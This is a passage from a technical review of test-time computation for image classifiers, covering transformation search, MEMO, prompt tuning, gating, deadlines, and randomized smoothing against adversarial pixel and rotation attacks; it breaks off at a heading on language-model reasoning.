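MEMO beat averaging in four of these five cases, by between 0.3 and 5.9 points. It also reduced error on ImageNet-C, where averaging increased it. For the vision transformer, MEMO lowered the mean corruption error from 49.4% to 40.6%, while averaging raised it to 53.0%.

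Part of MEMO's gain can come from a much simpler adjustment. Many networks rescale their internal activity using averages stored during training, and MEMO by default mixes in averages from the current picture. With the plain ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C, this adjustment alone lowered the error by 5.3 points, from 76.7 to 71.4. Adding the copies and the gradient step lowered it by another 1.5 points, to 69.9. With the vision transformer, however, the copies and the gradient step accounted for most of the gain.

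The adjustment took 0.025 seconds per picture with a ResNet-50. With 64 copies, MEMO took 0.97 seconds, about 39 times as long as the adjustment, and averaging took 0.77 seconds. With four copies, MEMO took 0.10 seconds and averaging took 0.06. Four or eight copies gave much of the gain. Most of the time with 64 copies went to creating them one after another, and a better program could create them in parallel. If a backward pass counts as one evaluation, as it does for Lindner and colleagues, MEMO needs 2N + 1 evaluations for N copies, or 129 for 64 copies.

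Shu, Nie and colleagues (2022), in *Test-Time Prompt Tuning for Zero-Shot Generalization in Vision-Language Models*, adapted the idea to CLIP. Their method leaves the network unchanged and adjusts only the vectors that represent the prompt, the words "a photo of a" before each class name. It classifies the original picture and 63 random crops, then keeps the 10% of these views with the most confident predictions, about six. It then takes one gradient step on the prompt vectors to make the average prediction over the kept views more confident.

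The filter removes crops that miss the object and leave CLIP unsure, but it cannot remove a crop that clearly shows something else, such as a lake behind a pizza. With a ResNet-50 version of CLIP, average accuracy over ImageNet and four variants rose from 44.2% to 45.9% without the filter and to 47.3% with it. On ImageNet-A, the filter accounted for 3.0 of the 4.8 points gained. Accuracy levelled off at around 64 views, though eight views already gave a gain of over two points.

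Prompt tuning requires computation beyond processing the views. Changing the prompt changes the description of every class, so the program must rerun CLIP's text network on all 1,000 ImageNet class names for each picture. With fixed prompts, it can process the class names once in advance. Shu and colleagues also tested an ensemble of 80 handwritten prompts, which raised the average accuracy of a larger CLIP model from 59.1% to 61.2%, compared with 62.4% for prompt tuning. The ensemble provided almost two thirds of prompt tuning's gain with a single image pass per picture.

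## When the extra computation is worth paying

A search can worsen an image that needed no correction. Singhal and colleagues measured this on ImageNet with three classifiers not specially trained for rotation. They tested each classifier with and without FoCal's search over eight rotations, on both upright photographs and photographs rotated by a random multiple of 45 degrees.

| Classifier | Upright, alone (%) | Upright, with search (%) | Rotated, alone (%) | Rotated, with search (%) | Break-even share (%) |
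|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 73.3 | 64.4 | 49.0 | 62.4 | 40 |
| Vision transformer | 79.4 | 72.7 | 58.8 | 71.2 | 35 |
| CLIP | 77.1 | 75.2 | 67.0 | 73.9 | 22 |

The last column follows from the other four. For the vision transformer, the search loses 6.7 points on upright photographs and gains 12.4 on rotated ones. If a share s of all inputs is rotated, searching every input changes overall accuracy by

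s × gain − (1 − s) × loss,

which is zero when s = loss/(loss + gain) = 6.7/19.1, or 35%. Below that share, searching every input makes the labels worse on average, even if computation is free.

The rotations included zero degrees, so about one in eight photographs in the rotated set was upright. If we count only the photographs that were turned, the break-even shares are 35%, 31% and 19%. These shares are high, given that Lindner and colleagues expect only a minority of real inputs to be strongly transformed.

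FoCal took its score from CLIP alone in these tests, so it rotated a given photograph the same way whichever classifier was used. The losses differ because some classifiers lose less accuracy than others when a photograph is wrongly rotated. The vision transformer is about 23.5 points less accurate on rotated photographs than on upright ones. Its loss of 6.7 points therefore suggests that the search wrongly rotated about 28% of the upright photographs, and the same calculation for the ResNet-50 gives 32%. This fits the earlier ablation, in which the CLIP term alone chose the wrong rotation 31% of the time.

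Adding the diffusion term reduced the share of wrong choices in that ablation to 10.5%. If the harm fell in proportion, the vision transformer would lose about 2.3 points on upright photographs, and its break-even share would drop from 31% to 13% or less. The search would then require computation equivalent to about 56 passes per photograph instead of eight.

A canonicalizer that takes less computation can do more harm. Singhal and colleagues also tried the small networks of Mondal and colleagues, which had been trained on other datasets. With the best of these, the vision transformer's accuracy fell from 79.4% to 63.7% on upright photographs and rose only from 58.8% to 60.5% on rotated ones, so about 90% of the photographs would have to be rotated for the network to break even. FoCal did much less harm on the smaller datasets CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL10, where it lowered accuracy on upright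 pictures by 0.1 to 1.3 points.

### Searching only the inputs that need it

Lindner and colleagues limit the harm with two gates, which are tests that need little computation. The selection gate scores the original input and starts a search only if the score is above a threshold τ. The acceptance gate keeps the original input unless the search result has a lower score.

The acceptance gate has the same effect as including the unchanged input among the candidates. FoCal's eight rotations already include the unchanged input, so the gate would have prevented none of the losses on ImageNet. In those cases, a sideways version scored lower than the upright one.

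Lindner and colleagues made the acceptance gate stricter by adding a margin: they accepted a correction only if it lowered the score by at least 0.1, after rescaling the scores by their range on a validation set. On the TU Berlin sketches, this gave a better balance between accuracy on distorted and undistorted inputs, but it reduced the highest accuracy they could reach on distorted sketches. They also needed the margin for the vision transformer on SI-Score.

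Raising τ protects more undistorted inputs but leaves more distorted ones uncorrected. On EMNIST and ModelNet10, the gates preserved most of the accuracy on undistorted inputs and gave a large gain on distorted ones, though less than searching every input did. The trade-off was best on MNIST, where accuracy rose substantially on distorted digits and fell only slightly on the others. On TU Berlin, the gains on one kind of input were closer in size to the losses on the other.

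These results may be better than a user would get in practice. Lindner and colleagues set τ with validation data that they had distorted in the same way as the test data, and a user may not know which distortions to expect. They measured distorted and undistorted inputs separately because they lacked a dataset with a realistic mixture of the two. SI-Score is also easy to gate, because its pasted backgrounds look unusual even when the object is upright.

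The selection gate also saves computation. If the score comes from the classifier's own outputs or features, one pass gives both the score and a label for any input that skips the search. When the gate flags a share p of inputs and each search takes N evaluations, the average is

1 + p × N passes per input.

If 10% of inputs are flagged and each search takes 60 evaluations, searching only the flagged inputs takes an average of 7 passes per input instead of 60, including one initial pass for every input. The flagged share includes false alarms, so it can be much larger than the share that needs correcting.

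FoCal could use a similar gate. In a preliminary experiment, Singhal and colleagues scored each picture in its original orientation and after a quarter turn in each direction, then compared the difference in scores with a threshold. This method distinguished upright pictures from others with 95% accuracy. An upside-down picture is probably the hardest case, since neither quarter turn makes it upright.

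Suppose the check is wrong for 5% of upright photographs and 5% of rotated ones. If 10% of all photographs are rotated, the check flags 14% of them all, and about a third of those flags are false alarms. If only 1% are rotated, about five out of six flagged photographs are upright. Three of the eight orientations have already been scored when a photograph is flagged, so it needs five more CLIP passes. With 10% rotated, the average is 3 + 0.14 × 5 = 3.7 passes per photograph, a little under half the eight needed to search all orientations.

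The effect on accuracy depends on which upright photographs the check flags. If it flags them at random, the vision transformer's loss on upright photographs falls from 6.7 points to 0.3, and the break-even share falls from 31% to about 2%. But the check and the search use the same score, so the check is likely to flag the photographs that the search would turn the wrong way. In the worst case, every false alarm turns a correct label into a wrong one, so the loss is 5 points and the break-even share is about 26%. Singhal and colleagues do not report classification accuracy with the check, so the true values could be anywhere between these two cases.

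### Retraining the classifier instead

A network trained on distorted images needs one pass per input and often gives more accurate labels than test-time search. Lindner and colleagues compared the two methods on four datasets. Each cell in the table gives accuracy on the original test inputs, followed by accuracy on distorted ones.

| Dataset | Search, best untrained score (%) | Search, trained score (%) | Training on distorted inputs (%) |
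|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.1 / 89.8 | 98.6 / 98.1 | 99.2 / 98.7 |
| EMNIST | 64.4 / 56.1 | 76.7 / 75.6 | 83.2 / 82.1 |
| TU Berlin | 34.0 / 28.1 | 35.0 / 31.2 | 42.4 / 40.7 |
| ModelNet10 | 60.6 / 59.6 | 70.1 / 68.2 | 80.1 / 83.9 |

On distorted inputs, retraining beat search with an untrained score by 9 points on MNIST and 26 on EMNIST. Retraining was also better on the original inputs, because the search had no gate and transformed many of them needlessly. Equivariant networks did even better on two of the datasets, reaching 84.1% and 83.9% on the two versions of EMNIST and 87.8% on both versions of ModelNet10.

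An equivariant network can do well on rotated images even without rotated training data. Schmidt and Stober built equivariance to quarter turns into a network's layers, trained it on upright digits, and tested it on rotated ones. It was more accurate than their search at most angles. However, the network handles only the rotations built into it, while the search can also try scalings and shears.

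Search can be more accurate than retraining. On the rotated objects of SI-Score, search with the original vision transformer was 8 points more accurate than a version that Schmidt and Stober had fine-tuned on rotated and rescaled pictures. Fine-tuning also lowered accuracy from 54.9% to 45.3% on the part of the benchmark where objects vary in size, while search left it almost unchanged at 55.1%. In a small test on rotated CIFAR-10 pictures, Singhal and colleagues got 72.0% accuracy from data augmentation alone, 72.1% from FoCal alone and 73.2% from both.

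The amount of training probably explains some of the disagreement. Lindner and colleagues trained small networks from scratch on small datasets, with 100 epochs (complete passes through the training set) for digits and letters. A large network already trained on upright photographs may need more than a short round of fine-tuning to handle every angle equally well.

Suppose retraining takes five epochs on ImageNet's 1.28 million training images. A backward pass takes roughly twice the work of a forward pass, so each image takes the equivalent of about three forward passes per epoch, for a total of about 19.2 million forward passes. The table shows how many inputs can be searched before the extra computation equals that total.

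| Search | Extra passes per input | Inputs that match the retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 17 rotations, one pass each | 16 | 1,200,000 |
| 60 evaluations | 59 | 325,000 |
| 119 candidates, 50 dropout passes each | 5,949 | 3,200 |

Counting backward passes as Lindner and colleagues do would reduce the numbers in the last column by a third. A selection gate that flags 10% of inputs for search raises them roughly tenfold, because only searched inputs count. Retraining would soon save computation for a website that receives a million images a day, but might never do so for a laboratory that classifies a few thousand a year.

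Search can also require a lot of computation beforehand. Tuning one score on MNIST took Lindner and colleagues up to 12.6 million evaluations. Training the classifier for 100 epochs on 54,000 digits took the equivalent of about 16 million, so anyone with enough computation to tune a score this way has nearly enough to train a new classifier.

On EMNIST, Lindner and colleagues used a gate that kept the original classifier for inputs that looked normal and sent the rest to a second classifier trained on distorted characters. This worked better than gated search with a trained score. It takes at most one extra pass for each flagged input and leaves the labels of all other inputs unchanged. Lindner and colleagues conclude that a second model of this kind is generally more effective than canonicalization.

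Training with augmentation requires the right to retrain the classifier and suitable training data. A company may sell access to a classifier without releasing its parameters, or a hospital may no longer be allowed to use the images that trained its model. Sometimes nobody knows which distortions will occur until the inputs arrive. Singhal and colleagues add that augmentation works less well for classes with few training examples, and that a badly chosen range of distortions can lower accuracy for some classes.

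The choice of search also depends on the user's access to the classifier. FoCal needs only the classifier's final label, because its score comes from other models. Logit energy needs the logits, dropout averaging needs control over units inside the network, and nearest-neighbour scores need both internal features and stored training examples. A user who can see only the classifier's label therefore cannot use the scores that did best in Lindner and colleagues' comparison.

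### Pictures that arrive faster than the search can finish

Many experiments give a method unlimited time for each input. *Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Under Computational Time Constraints* (Alfarra, Itani and colleagues, 2023) instead simulates a stream that delivers images at a constant rate, matched to the speed of the plain classifier. A method that takes k times as long can process only one batch in k, and the classifier labels the rest without further adaptation.

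The table gives some results for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C. They come from tests of test-time adaptation, not transformation search. AdaBN replaces averages stored during training with averages from the current images, and Tent takes gradient steps that make the predictions more confident. DDA uses an image generator to clean each image before classification.

| Method | Time relative to the stream | Error with unlimited time (%) | Error on the stream (%) |
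|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 1 | 82.0 | 82.0 |
| AdaBN | 1 | 68.5 | 68.5 |
| Tent | 3 | 57.3 | 61.6 |
| MEMO | 54 | 76.3 | 81.9 |
| DDA | 810 | 64.4 | 82.0 |

MEMO treats each picture separately, so its 5.7-point gain applies to only one picture in 54 and averages about 0.1 point across all of them. DDA loses its whole advantage for the same reason. Tent processes a third of the batches but keeps more than four fifths of its gain, because its changes to the network also help with later pictures.

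As with MEMO and DDA, correcting one picture with transformation search does not help with the next. If FoCal took eight times as long as the vision transformer, its 12.4-point gain on rotated photographs would shrink to about 1.6 points on such a stream. A camera mounted at a fixed tilt would be an exception, because a program could search the first few pictures and then apply the same rotation to the rest.

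Alfarra and colleagues' main test assumes that a second copy of the classifier labels the skipped pictures with no extra computation. *Tempora* (Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo, 2026) drops this assumption. It simulates a system that has one processor and holds only the latest batch in memory. If a new batch arrives before the held one is processed, the held one is lost and counts as wrong. A method that processes a share α of the batches therefore beats the plain classifier only if its accuracy on those batches exceeds the plain classifier's accuracy divided by α.

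When pictures arrive at a fixed interval, a search that takes k times that interval processes only one picture in k, so it must be k times as accurate as the plain classifier to get as many pictures right. For the vision transformer on rotated photographs, search raises accuracy from 58.8% to 71.2%, so k can be at most 1.21. Schmidt and Stober's tree search raised accuracy on distorted MNIST from 50.2% to 88.9%, so k can be at most 1.77.

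To process every picture from a camera, a search must finish before the next picture arrives, however many passes it uses. FoCal's search over eight rotations took 0.47 seconds on an old graphics card, so it can process every picture at one per second. At 30 per second, it would process about one in 14. A search with a small digit classifier takes far less time.

Sreeram and colleagues also consider users who will accept a late answer but value it less. The value of a correct answer is multiplied by

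1/(1 + delay/(T − λ)),

where λ is the time the plain classifier takes, the delay is any time beyond that, and T is the total time at which an answer has lost half its value. Suppose that λ is 40 milliseconds and T is 200. FoCal's gain with the vision transformer would then justify a delay of at most 34 milliseconds, since a longer one would remove more value than the extra correct labels add.

Measurements on a desktop graphics card show that deadlines can change which method is most accurate. Without time limits, an adaptation method called CMF was the most accurate on 10 of ImageNet-C's 15 kinds of corruption. In 240 tests with time limits, it came first in 29 and did worse than the plain classifier in 79. When pictures arrived as fast as the plain classifier could process them, CMF processed a quarter of the batches and got 11.5% of all pictures right. The plain classifier got 18.2% right,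 and AdaBN, which adds about 3% to the running time, got 30.8%.

The best methods were also different on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small single-board computer, because programs for ordinary processors are less well optimised for computing gradients. For transformation search on small devices, this probably favours plain random search over gradient refinement, though Sreeram and colleagues tested neither. They left out MEMO and DDA because they thought the gains were unlikely to justify the delay.

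Transformation search has one advantage on a device with a fixed budget for extra computation, such as a battery-powered drone: it never alters the classifier, so the device can go back to ordinary classification when the budget runs out. Sreeram and colleagues let each adaptation method run until its budget ran out and then froze the network. With a one-second budget, five of the six gradient-based methods left the network with 0.1% accuracy on the remaining pictures. Random search can also stop partway through a picture and return the best candidate found so far.

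Search also needs no time to adjust when conditions change, so it can correct the first image after a change as well as the hundredth. Adaptation methods may need time, and *On the Learnability of Test-Time Adaptation* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines a measure of how long a method takes after a distribution shift to bring its excess error below a target and keep it there with high probability.

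### Uses proposed for slow search

Schmidt and Stober recommend their search for tasks in which robustness matters more than speed. Their examples, none of which they tested, are classifying X-rays, satellite and drone pictures of crops and forests, telescope images of celestial objects, and microscope images of proteins. Of the pictures they did test, traffic signs come closest to a practical use, but a car has to read them quickly, and Schmidt and Stober consider the search too slow for many real-time tasks, such as understanding video.

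Later work has tested only some of the proposed uses. Lindner and colleagues mention microscopy, aerial pictures, sketches and documents. Their datasets include sketches and isolated characters, which are at least related to document analysis, but no microscopy or aerial pictures. Singhal and colleagues have robots and self-driving cars in mind, and their experiments include virtual rooms and real videos of objects.

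Even when there is plenty of time, search is more likely to help with distortions that the training data lack, such as an unusual magnification, than with those the data already cover. Satellite, telescope and many microscope images have no natural upright position, so their training sets contain objects at every angle. A classifier trained on them should depend less on orientation, and no rotation is better represented than the others. Rotated copies are also realistic training examples, so augmentation is an easy alternative to search.

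Chest X-rays have a standard position, so a score could be used to detect it. But if a hospital's equipment already produces nearly all of them the right way up, the share that needs correcting may be well below the break-even point. A search that allows mirror images would also be dangerous. In a few people the heart lies on the right side of the chest, and the search would mirror their X-rays to look normal, removing a feature that a doctor needs to see.

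The closest medical evidence is the earlier finding that averaging predictions over transformed copies usually lowered accuracy on medical images. A search that scores transformations well might avoid this, but the finding is a reason to test a search on the actual images before relying on it.

### A rule for deciding

The considerations above fit into one inequality. Let s be the share of inputs that need correcting, g the gain in accuracy on those inputs, and h the loss on all others. Let V be the cost of an error, K the average number of extra passes per input, and c the price of a pass. Search is worth its computation if

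V × (s × g − (1 − s) × h) > c × K.

The expression in brackets is the number of errors avoided per input. If it is negative, the search adds errors, so it isn't worth running even if it takes less computation or the errors are more serious. If it is positive, dividing K by it gives the number of passes needed to avoid one error.

The next table applies this to the vision transformer and FoCal's eight rotations, where s is the share of photographs that are really rotated. A negative number means the search causes errors. In the columns for the check, the check is assumed to be wrong for a random 5% of photographs of each kind, which is a favourable assumption.

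| Share rotated | Errors avoided per 1,000, always searching | Passes per avoided error | Errors avoided per 1,000, with the check | Passes per avoided error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −65 | – | −2 | – |
| 10% | −45 | – | 11 | 330 |
| 50% | 42 | 190 | 70 | 78 |
| 100% | 151 | 53 | 144 | 54 |

When 10% of photographs are rotated, always searching does harm, but adding the check makes the search useful, at about 330 CLIP passes per avoided error. Those passes take about 19 seconds of processor time at the speed Singhal and colleagues measured, which costs about half a cent if the processor costs one dollar an hour. An error costs more than that in most uses, so the price of computation will seldom decide whether to search. Harm to upright photographs and missed deadlines are more likely to decide it.

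If answers must arrive by a deadline, the user should count every late answer as an error when measuring g and h. If some errors matter more than others, each term needs its own V. For example, a wrong label on an ordinary upright picture may be more serious than one on a sideways picture if a person will inspect all the odd-looking pictures.

The same inequality applies to retraining, with its one-time computation divided by the number of inputs the new classifier will process. For a million inputs, the 19.2 million passes in the earlier example come to about 19 per input. That is fewer than the 59 extra passes of an ungated search with 60 evaluations, but more than the 6 extra passes of a gated search that flags 10% of inputs. The gated search is then the better choice only if it is about as accurate as the retrained network.

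A user can estimate s, g and h from a labelled sample of real inputs. In a sample of 1,000 with 10% rotated, only about 100 inputs can be used to estimate the gain g. If the search changes whether the classifier is correct on 30 of those, the estimate has a standard error of about 5 points. The loss h must be measured more precisely because it applies to nine times as many inputs, so an error of one point in h shifts the result as much as an error of nine points in g.

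## Spending computation against an attacker

Testing on ordinary inputs measures how often a search helps when nobody is trying to defeat it, but an attacker looks for the inputs on which it fails. Suppose the search returns the wrong label for one photograph at 5% of angles. Someone who tries 20 random angles has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of finding one that fails, and someone who tries 100 will almost certainly find one. A search that is 95% accurate on random rotations can therefore give almost no protection against an attacker who chooses the rotation.

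In *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020) tested a plain classifier against a rotation attack. The classifier labelled 76% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly. For each photograph, the attack tried 100 random angles within 30 degrees of upright and kept the one with the highest loss, which reduced accuracy to 56%. The same attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 91% to 26%.

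In theory, canonicalization defeats this attacker completely, because an exact search returns the same label for every member of an orbit. A real search tries only some angles. With 17 rotations spaced 22.5 degrees apart, the best candidate for a randomly turned digit is 5.6 degrees from upright on average, but an attacker can make it 11.25 degrees every time, or can pick an angle at which the search selects a false minimum.

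An attacker who can also change pixels slightly does better to target the score. If a small change makes the search select a sideways picture, the attacker doesn't need to fool the classifier on the upright one. The earlier invented example shows how this attack interacts with the width of the search. The correct candidate scores −10, and the wrong candidates' scores average −7 with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose the attacker can lower any one wrong candidate's score by 1 relative to the correct candidate's.

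| Wrong candidates | Correct candidate wins, no attack | Correct candidate wins, under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 98% | 69% |
| 60 | 92% | 25% |
| 500 | 51% | 0% |

A wider search gives the attacker more wrong candidates to choose from. Extra dropout passes do not help against this, because the table already assumes scores without random error. If the search is gated, the attacker can also keep it from starting by holding the transformed picture's score below the threshold. A method like FoCal takes its score from models that anyone can download, so an attacker could practise on the score without access to the classifier.

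Nobody seems to have published an attack aimed at the score used in a transformation search, so it is unknown how hard such an attack would be. There is much more evidence on other defences that run extra forward passes on each input.

### A guarantee from many noisy copies

Randomized smoothing is the best understood of these defences. It classifies many copies of an image, each with random noise added to every pixel, and returns the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved exactly how much protection this gives against small pixel changes.

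They measure a change by its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. A change of length 1 could alter one pixel from black to white, or 1,000 pixels by 8 of the usual 255 brightness levels. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, and let p be the probability that the classifier gives a noisy copy the leading label. If p is above one half, no change shorter than

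R = σ · Φ^(-1)(p)

can alter the majority label, where Φ^(-1) is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius R is 0.64.

The proof is based on the worst possible classifier. Changing the picture shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies in one direction. Among all classifiers that give the leading label to a share p of the original cloud, the worst is the one where the label loses its majority after the smallest shift. Its boundary is flat and perpendicular to the direction of the shift. The noise along any single direction follows a bell curve, so this boundary lies σ · Φ^(-1)(p) from the cloud's original centre. When the cloud has moved that far, half of it is on the wrong side. With any other such classifier, the label keeps its majority for at least as large a shift, so the result requires no knowledge of the network.

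The program cannot compute p exactly and has to estimate it from n noisy copies. To be safe it uses a lower bound, chosen so that the bound is too high with probability at most a. The most favourable case is a unanimous vote. If the true probability is p, then n copies all agree with probability pⁿ. The smallest p that is still believable satisfies pⁿ = a, so p = a^(1/n), and the largest radius the program can ever certify is

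R_max = σ · Φ^(-1)(a^(1/n)).

The next table gives radii in multiples of σ for a = 0.001. The last column is for a more typical image, where 90% of the copies get the leading label.

| Noisy copies | All copies agree | 90% of copies agree |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50 | 0.76 |
| 1,000 | 2.46 | 1.11 |
| 10,000 | 3.20 | 1.23 |
| 100,000 | 3.81 | 1.26 |
| Unlimited | no limit | 1.28 |

Going from 1,000 copies to 100,000 takes 100 times as much computation. It extends the radius by 55% when all copies agree, or by about 14% in the typical case. A radius of 4σ would take about 218,000 copies, all in agreement.

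Cohen and colleagues used 100 copies to guess the leading label and another 100,000 to certify it, nearly 17 times the 5,950 passes of the full tree search. This took 110 seconds per ImageNet photograph on an RTX 2080 Ti. Voting without certifying took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies and reached 65% accuracy, though the program returned no label for 12% of photographs because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies, that share fell to 1%.

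The noise also lowers accuracy. Since 100,000 copies certify a radius of at most 3.81σ, a radius of 3 needs σ of at least 0.79, and noise that strong hides much of the picture. Cohen and colleagues certified correct labels for 49% of ImageNet photographs at radius 0.5, 37% at radius 1 and 12% at radius 3. The classifier that reached 12% labeled only 44% of photographs correctly with no attacker present. They also had to train their classifiers on noisy pictures, which transformation search does not require.

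### Certifying with fewer passes

Most of the 100,000 passes are unnecessary for a user who only wants to know whether the radius exceeds some fixed r, because that only requires testing whether p is above Φ(r/σ). For r = 0.5σ this threshold is 0.69, and 19 unanimous votes are enough to show that p exceeds it. For r = 2σ the threshold is 0.977, and 301 unanimous votes are needed.

*Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (2021) therefore samples in stages of increasing size and stops once the votes certify the radius or show that more sampling won't help. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) instead checks after every vote. Ordinary confidence bounds don't allow this, because with enough checks a lucky streak will eventually produce a false result. Voráček imagines a gambler who starts with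 one coin and bets on each vote at odds that would be fair if p were exactly at the threshold. In a fair game, the chance of ever reaching 1,000 coins is at most 1 in 1,000. If the gambler reaches 1,000, the program can therefore rule out the threshold with a = 0.001, however often it has checked.

On CIFAR-10 with σ = 1, the average number of copies was:

| Radius | Sampling in stages | Voráček's betting method |
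|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,976 | 531 |
| 1.25 | 3,593 | 2,169 |
| 2 | 4,623 | 2,130 |

Both averages are far below 100,000. They are also far above the minimum of 19 or 301, because pictures with p close to the threshold need very long runs. Time fell by less than the number of passes did. At radius 1.25, the betting method used 40% fewer copies but only 26% less time.

Other methods reduce the work but certify a smaller radius. Seferis, Kollias and Cheng (2024), in *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency*, find that using 10 to 100 times fewer copies usually shortens the radius by about 20%. This fits the table above, where using 1,000 copies instead of 100,000 shortens it by 12% for the typical picture and 35% for a unanimous one. *Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (2021) sets the number of copies separately for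 each picture. On ImageNet, this made certification more than four times as fast and reduced the radius by 0.10.

Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, avoid most of the passes. They run the classifier once, treat its features as a linear function of the noise, and work out the approximate distribution of the class probabilities. They then draw samples from that distribution, which takes almost no computation. This cut the time per picture by nearly a factor of ten, and by a factor of up to 494 on small devices such as a Raspberry Pi 4, which cannot run many copies in parallel. However, the confidence bound covers only the error from sampling the approximate distribution, so the certificate is sound only if the linear approximation is good, which is least certain for strong noise.

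Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, reduce the computation for a certificate further by accepting a weaker guarantee. They replace the certifying passes with a quick check on a single noisy copy, such as whether the classifier's confidence exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold using unlabelled pictures from the same source as the future inputs. The guarantee is that, on average, at most 5% of all future inputs will both have their label changed by an attacker and pass the check. Because this limit is a share of all inputs, the check could approve every input whose label an attacker changes if those make up only 4% of the total.

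On ImageNet, at a radius of 0.14, using the quick check instead of the full procedure reduced the work from 2,000 passes per picture to 51, 50 of which are used to choose the label. The share of pictures that received a certificate fell from 70% to 56%. If the program runs the full procedure whenever the quick check fails to certify a picture, the share is 72%, with an average of 829 passes per picture.

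An average guarantee of this kind protects a system against an attacker who tampers with whatever pictures arrive, but it offers much less assurance against one who also chooses which pictures to submit. Zargarbashi and colleagues state that the guarantee does not hold for any particular input, class or group of inputs, so an attacker who finds a kind of picture that fools the check can keep sending it.

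### Rotations chosen by an attacker

Smoothing can also protect against rotation if the noise is added to the angle. Fischer and colleagues classify many randomly rotated copies of a picture and take the majority label. If rotations combined exactly, so that turning a picture by 10 degrees and then by 20 were the same as turning it by 30, the formula for R would still hold with σ in degrees. A picture that gets the same label in 90% of copies at σ = 30 degrees would then keep that majority label under any rotation of up to 38 degrees.

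This rule fails for digital pictures because every rotation recomputes the pixels and blurs them slightly, so rotating a received picture back does not recover the original. Showing that the received picture keeps its label under further rotation therefore proves nothing about the original, which is the picture the user wants to know about.

Fischer and colleagues repair this with a second layer of smoothing. They bound the pixel error that redrawing can cause, then use ordinary pixel noise to make the label at each angle tolerate an error of that size. Each rotation needs its own noisy copies, so for ImageNet they used 50 rotations with 2,500 copies each, or 125,000 passes, which took about 100 seconds per picture. They certified correct labels against rotations of up to 30 degrees for 6% to 12% of photographs, depending on how cautious the error bound was, and for 50% to 61% on an easier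 version of ImageNet with ten classes. For these large pictures they estimated the error from random angles instead of bounding it for every angle, so the certificate formally covers only attackers who choose at random.

Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020), in *TSS*, closed that gap by certifying the picture at many closely spaced angles and calculating how much it can change between neighbouring ones. If the certified radius at every angle is larger than that change, every angle in between is safe too. This again multiplies the work. On CIFAR-10, 556 angles with up to 10,000 noisy copies each could take up to 5.56 million passes, but the program stops sampling at each angle once the answer is clear, and stops altogether at the first angle that fails.

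The next table compares their ImageNet results with those of an undefended classifier. The attacks in the last two columns adapt to the classifier under test.

| Attacker may change | Certified (%) | Smoothed, under attack (%) | Undefended, under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness by 40% | 70.0 | 70.4 | 18.4 |
| Position by 100 pixels | 50.0 | 69.2 | 46.2 |
| Angle by 30° | 30.4 | 37.8 | 37.0 |
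| Size by 30% | 26.4 | 36.4 | 49.8 |

Smoothing works very well against brightness changes, and the certificate covers nearly every picture that survives the attacks. For rotation, the extra computation provides a proof but almost no gain in accuracy, and for scaling, smoothing lowers accuracy by 13 points. Only rotation and scaling need pixel noise to absorb errors from redrawing the picture, and that noise probably causes much of the loss.

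These are also two of the three distortions that Inverse Transformation Search tries to undo. Smoothing provides a guarantee over 30 degrees of rotation for a minority of photographs. Canonicalization provides one over all rotations for every photograph, but only if the search finds a unique minimum exactly. Neither method extends easily to every distortion. *GSmooth* (2022) points out that earlier smoothing methods cover only transformations with simple mathematical properties.

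### Random transformations without a proof

A simpler defence, which provides no certificate, randomly blurs, crops, rotates or recolours the input before classifying it. It may also take a vote over several draws. This defence seems hard to attack because a pixel change that works for one draw may fail for the next.

A vote over transformed copies of an image can raise accuracy sharply when the attacker does not adapt to it. Fischer and colleagues tried a vote over 1,000 random rotations, with no allowance for redrawing errors. On photographs rotated by the worst of 100 angles, accuracy rose from 56% to 76%, the same as the plain classifier's accuracy on ordinary photographs. On CIFAR-10 it rose from 26% to 85%. They tested the classifier with and without the vote on the same rotated pictures, so the attacker could not choose new angles to defeat the vote.

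Randomness gives less protection than it seems to, because an attacker who knows the defence can run it many times, average the results, and look for a change to the input that works for most random draws. More draws make the average more accurate for both the attacker and the defender.

In *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022) built the strongest defence of this kind they could, using Bayesian optimisation to tune the transformations. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, its accuracy was 70% under a standard attack and 6% under a stronger attack they developed. The defence and its computation were the same in both tests, so the 70% reflected the weakness of the standard attack.

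Croce and colleagues (2022) reached a similar conclusion about a broader group of defences in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*. These defences change the input or the network at test time, usually by optimisation, and are the most similar to transformation search in the literature on attacks. Under careful evaluation, none significantly improved on the underlying classifier, and some weakened it while adding computation.

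Some gains seem to survive strong attacks. Averaging predictions over ordinary crops and mirror images has raised accuracy under such attacks without retraining. This gain is easier to believe than one from random transformations because the copies are fixed, so an attacker can calculate exactly how changing a pixel affects the average prediction. Both the attack and the defence need one pass per copy.

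*Class-Conditioned Transformation for Enhanced Robust Image Classification* (2025) reports larger gains, of more than 20 points in its best cases. The method alters the image towards each class in turn and returns the class that needs the smallest change. It relies on networks already trained on attacked images, so its computation adds to training instead of replacing it. The method also optimises at test time, and Croce and colleagues found that early figures for this kind of defence were too high.

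A test of transformation search should attack the whole procedure, including the score, the pruning and any gate. Attacking only the classifier and then running the search on the results would repeat the mistake behind the 70% figure. The pruning makes this difficult because a small pixel change has no effect on its output until it changes which candidate survives. Gradients therefore give the attacker little guidance, and the defence can look strong only because the attack is weak.

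### Longer reasoning in language models

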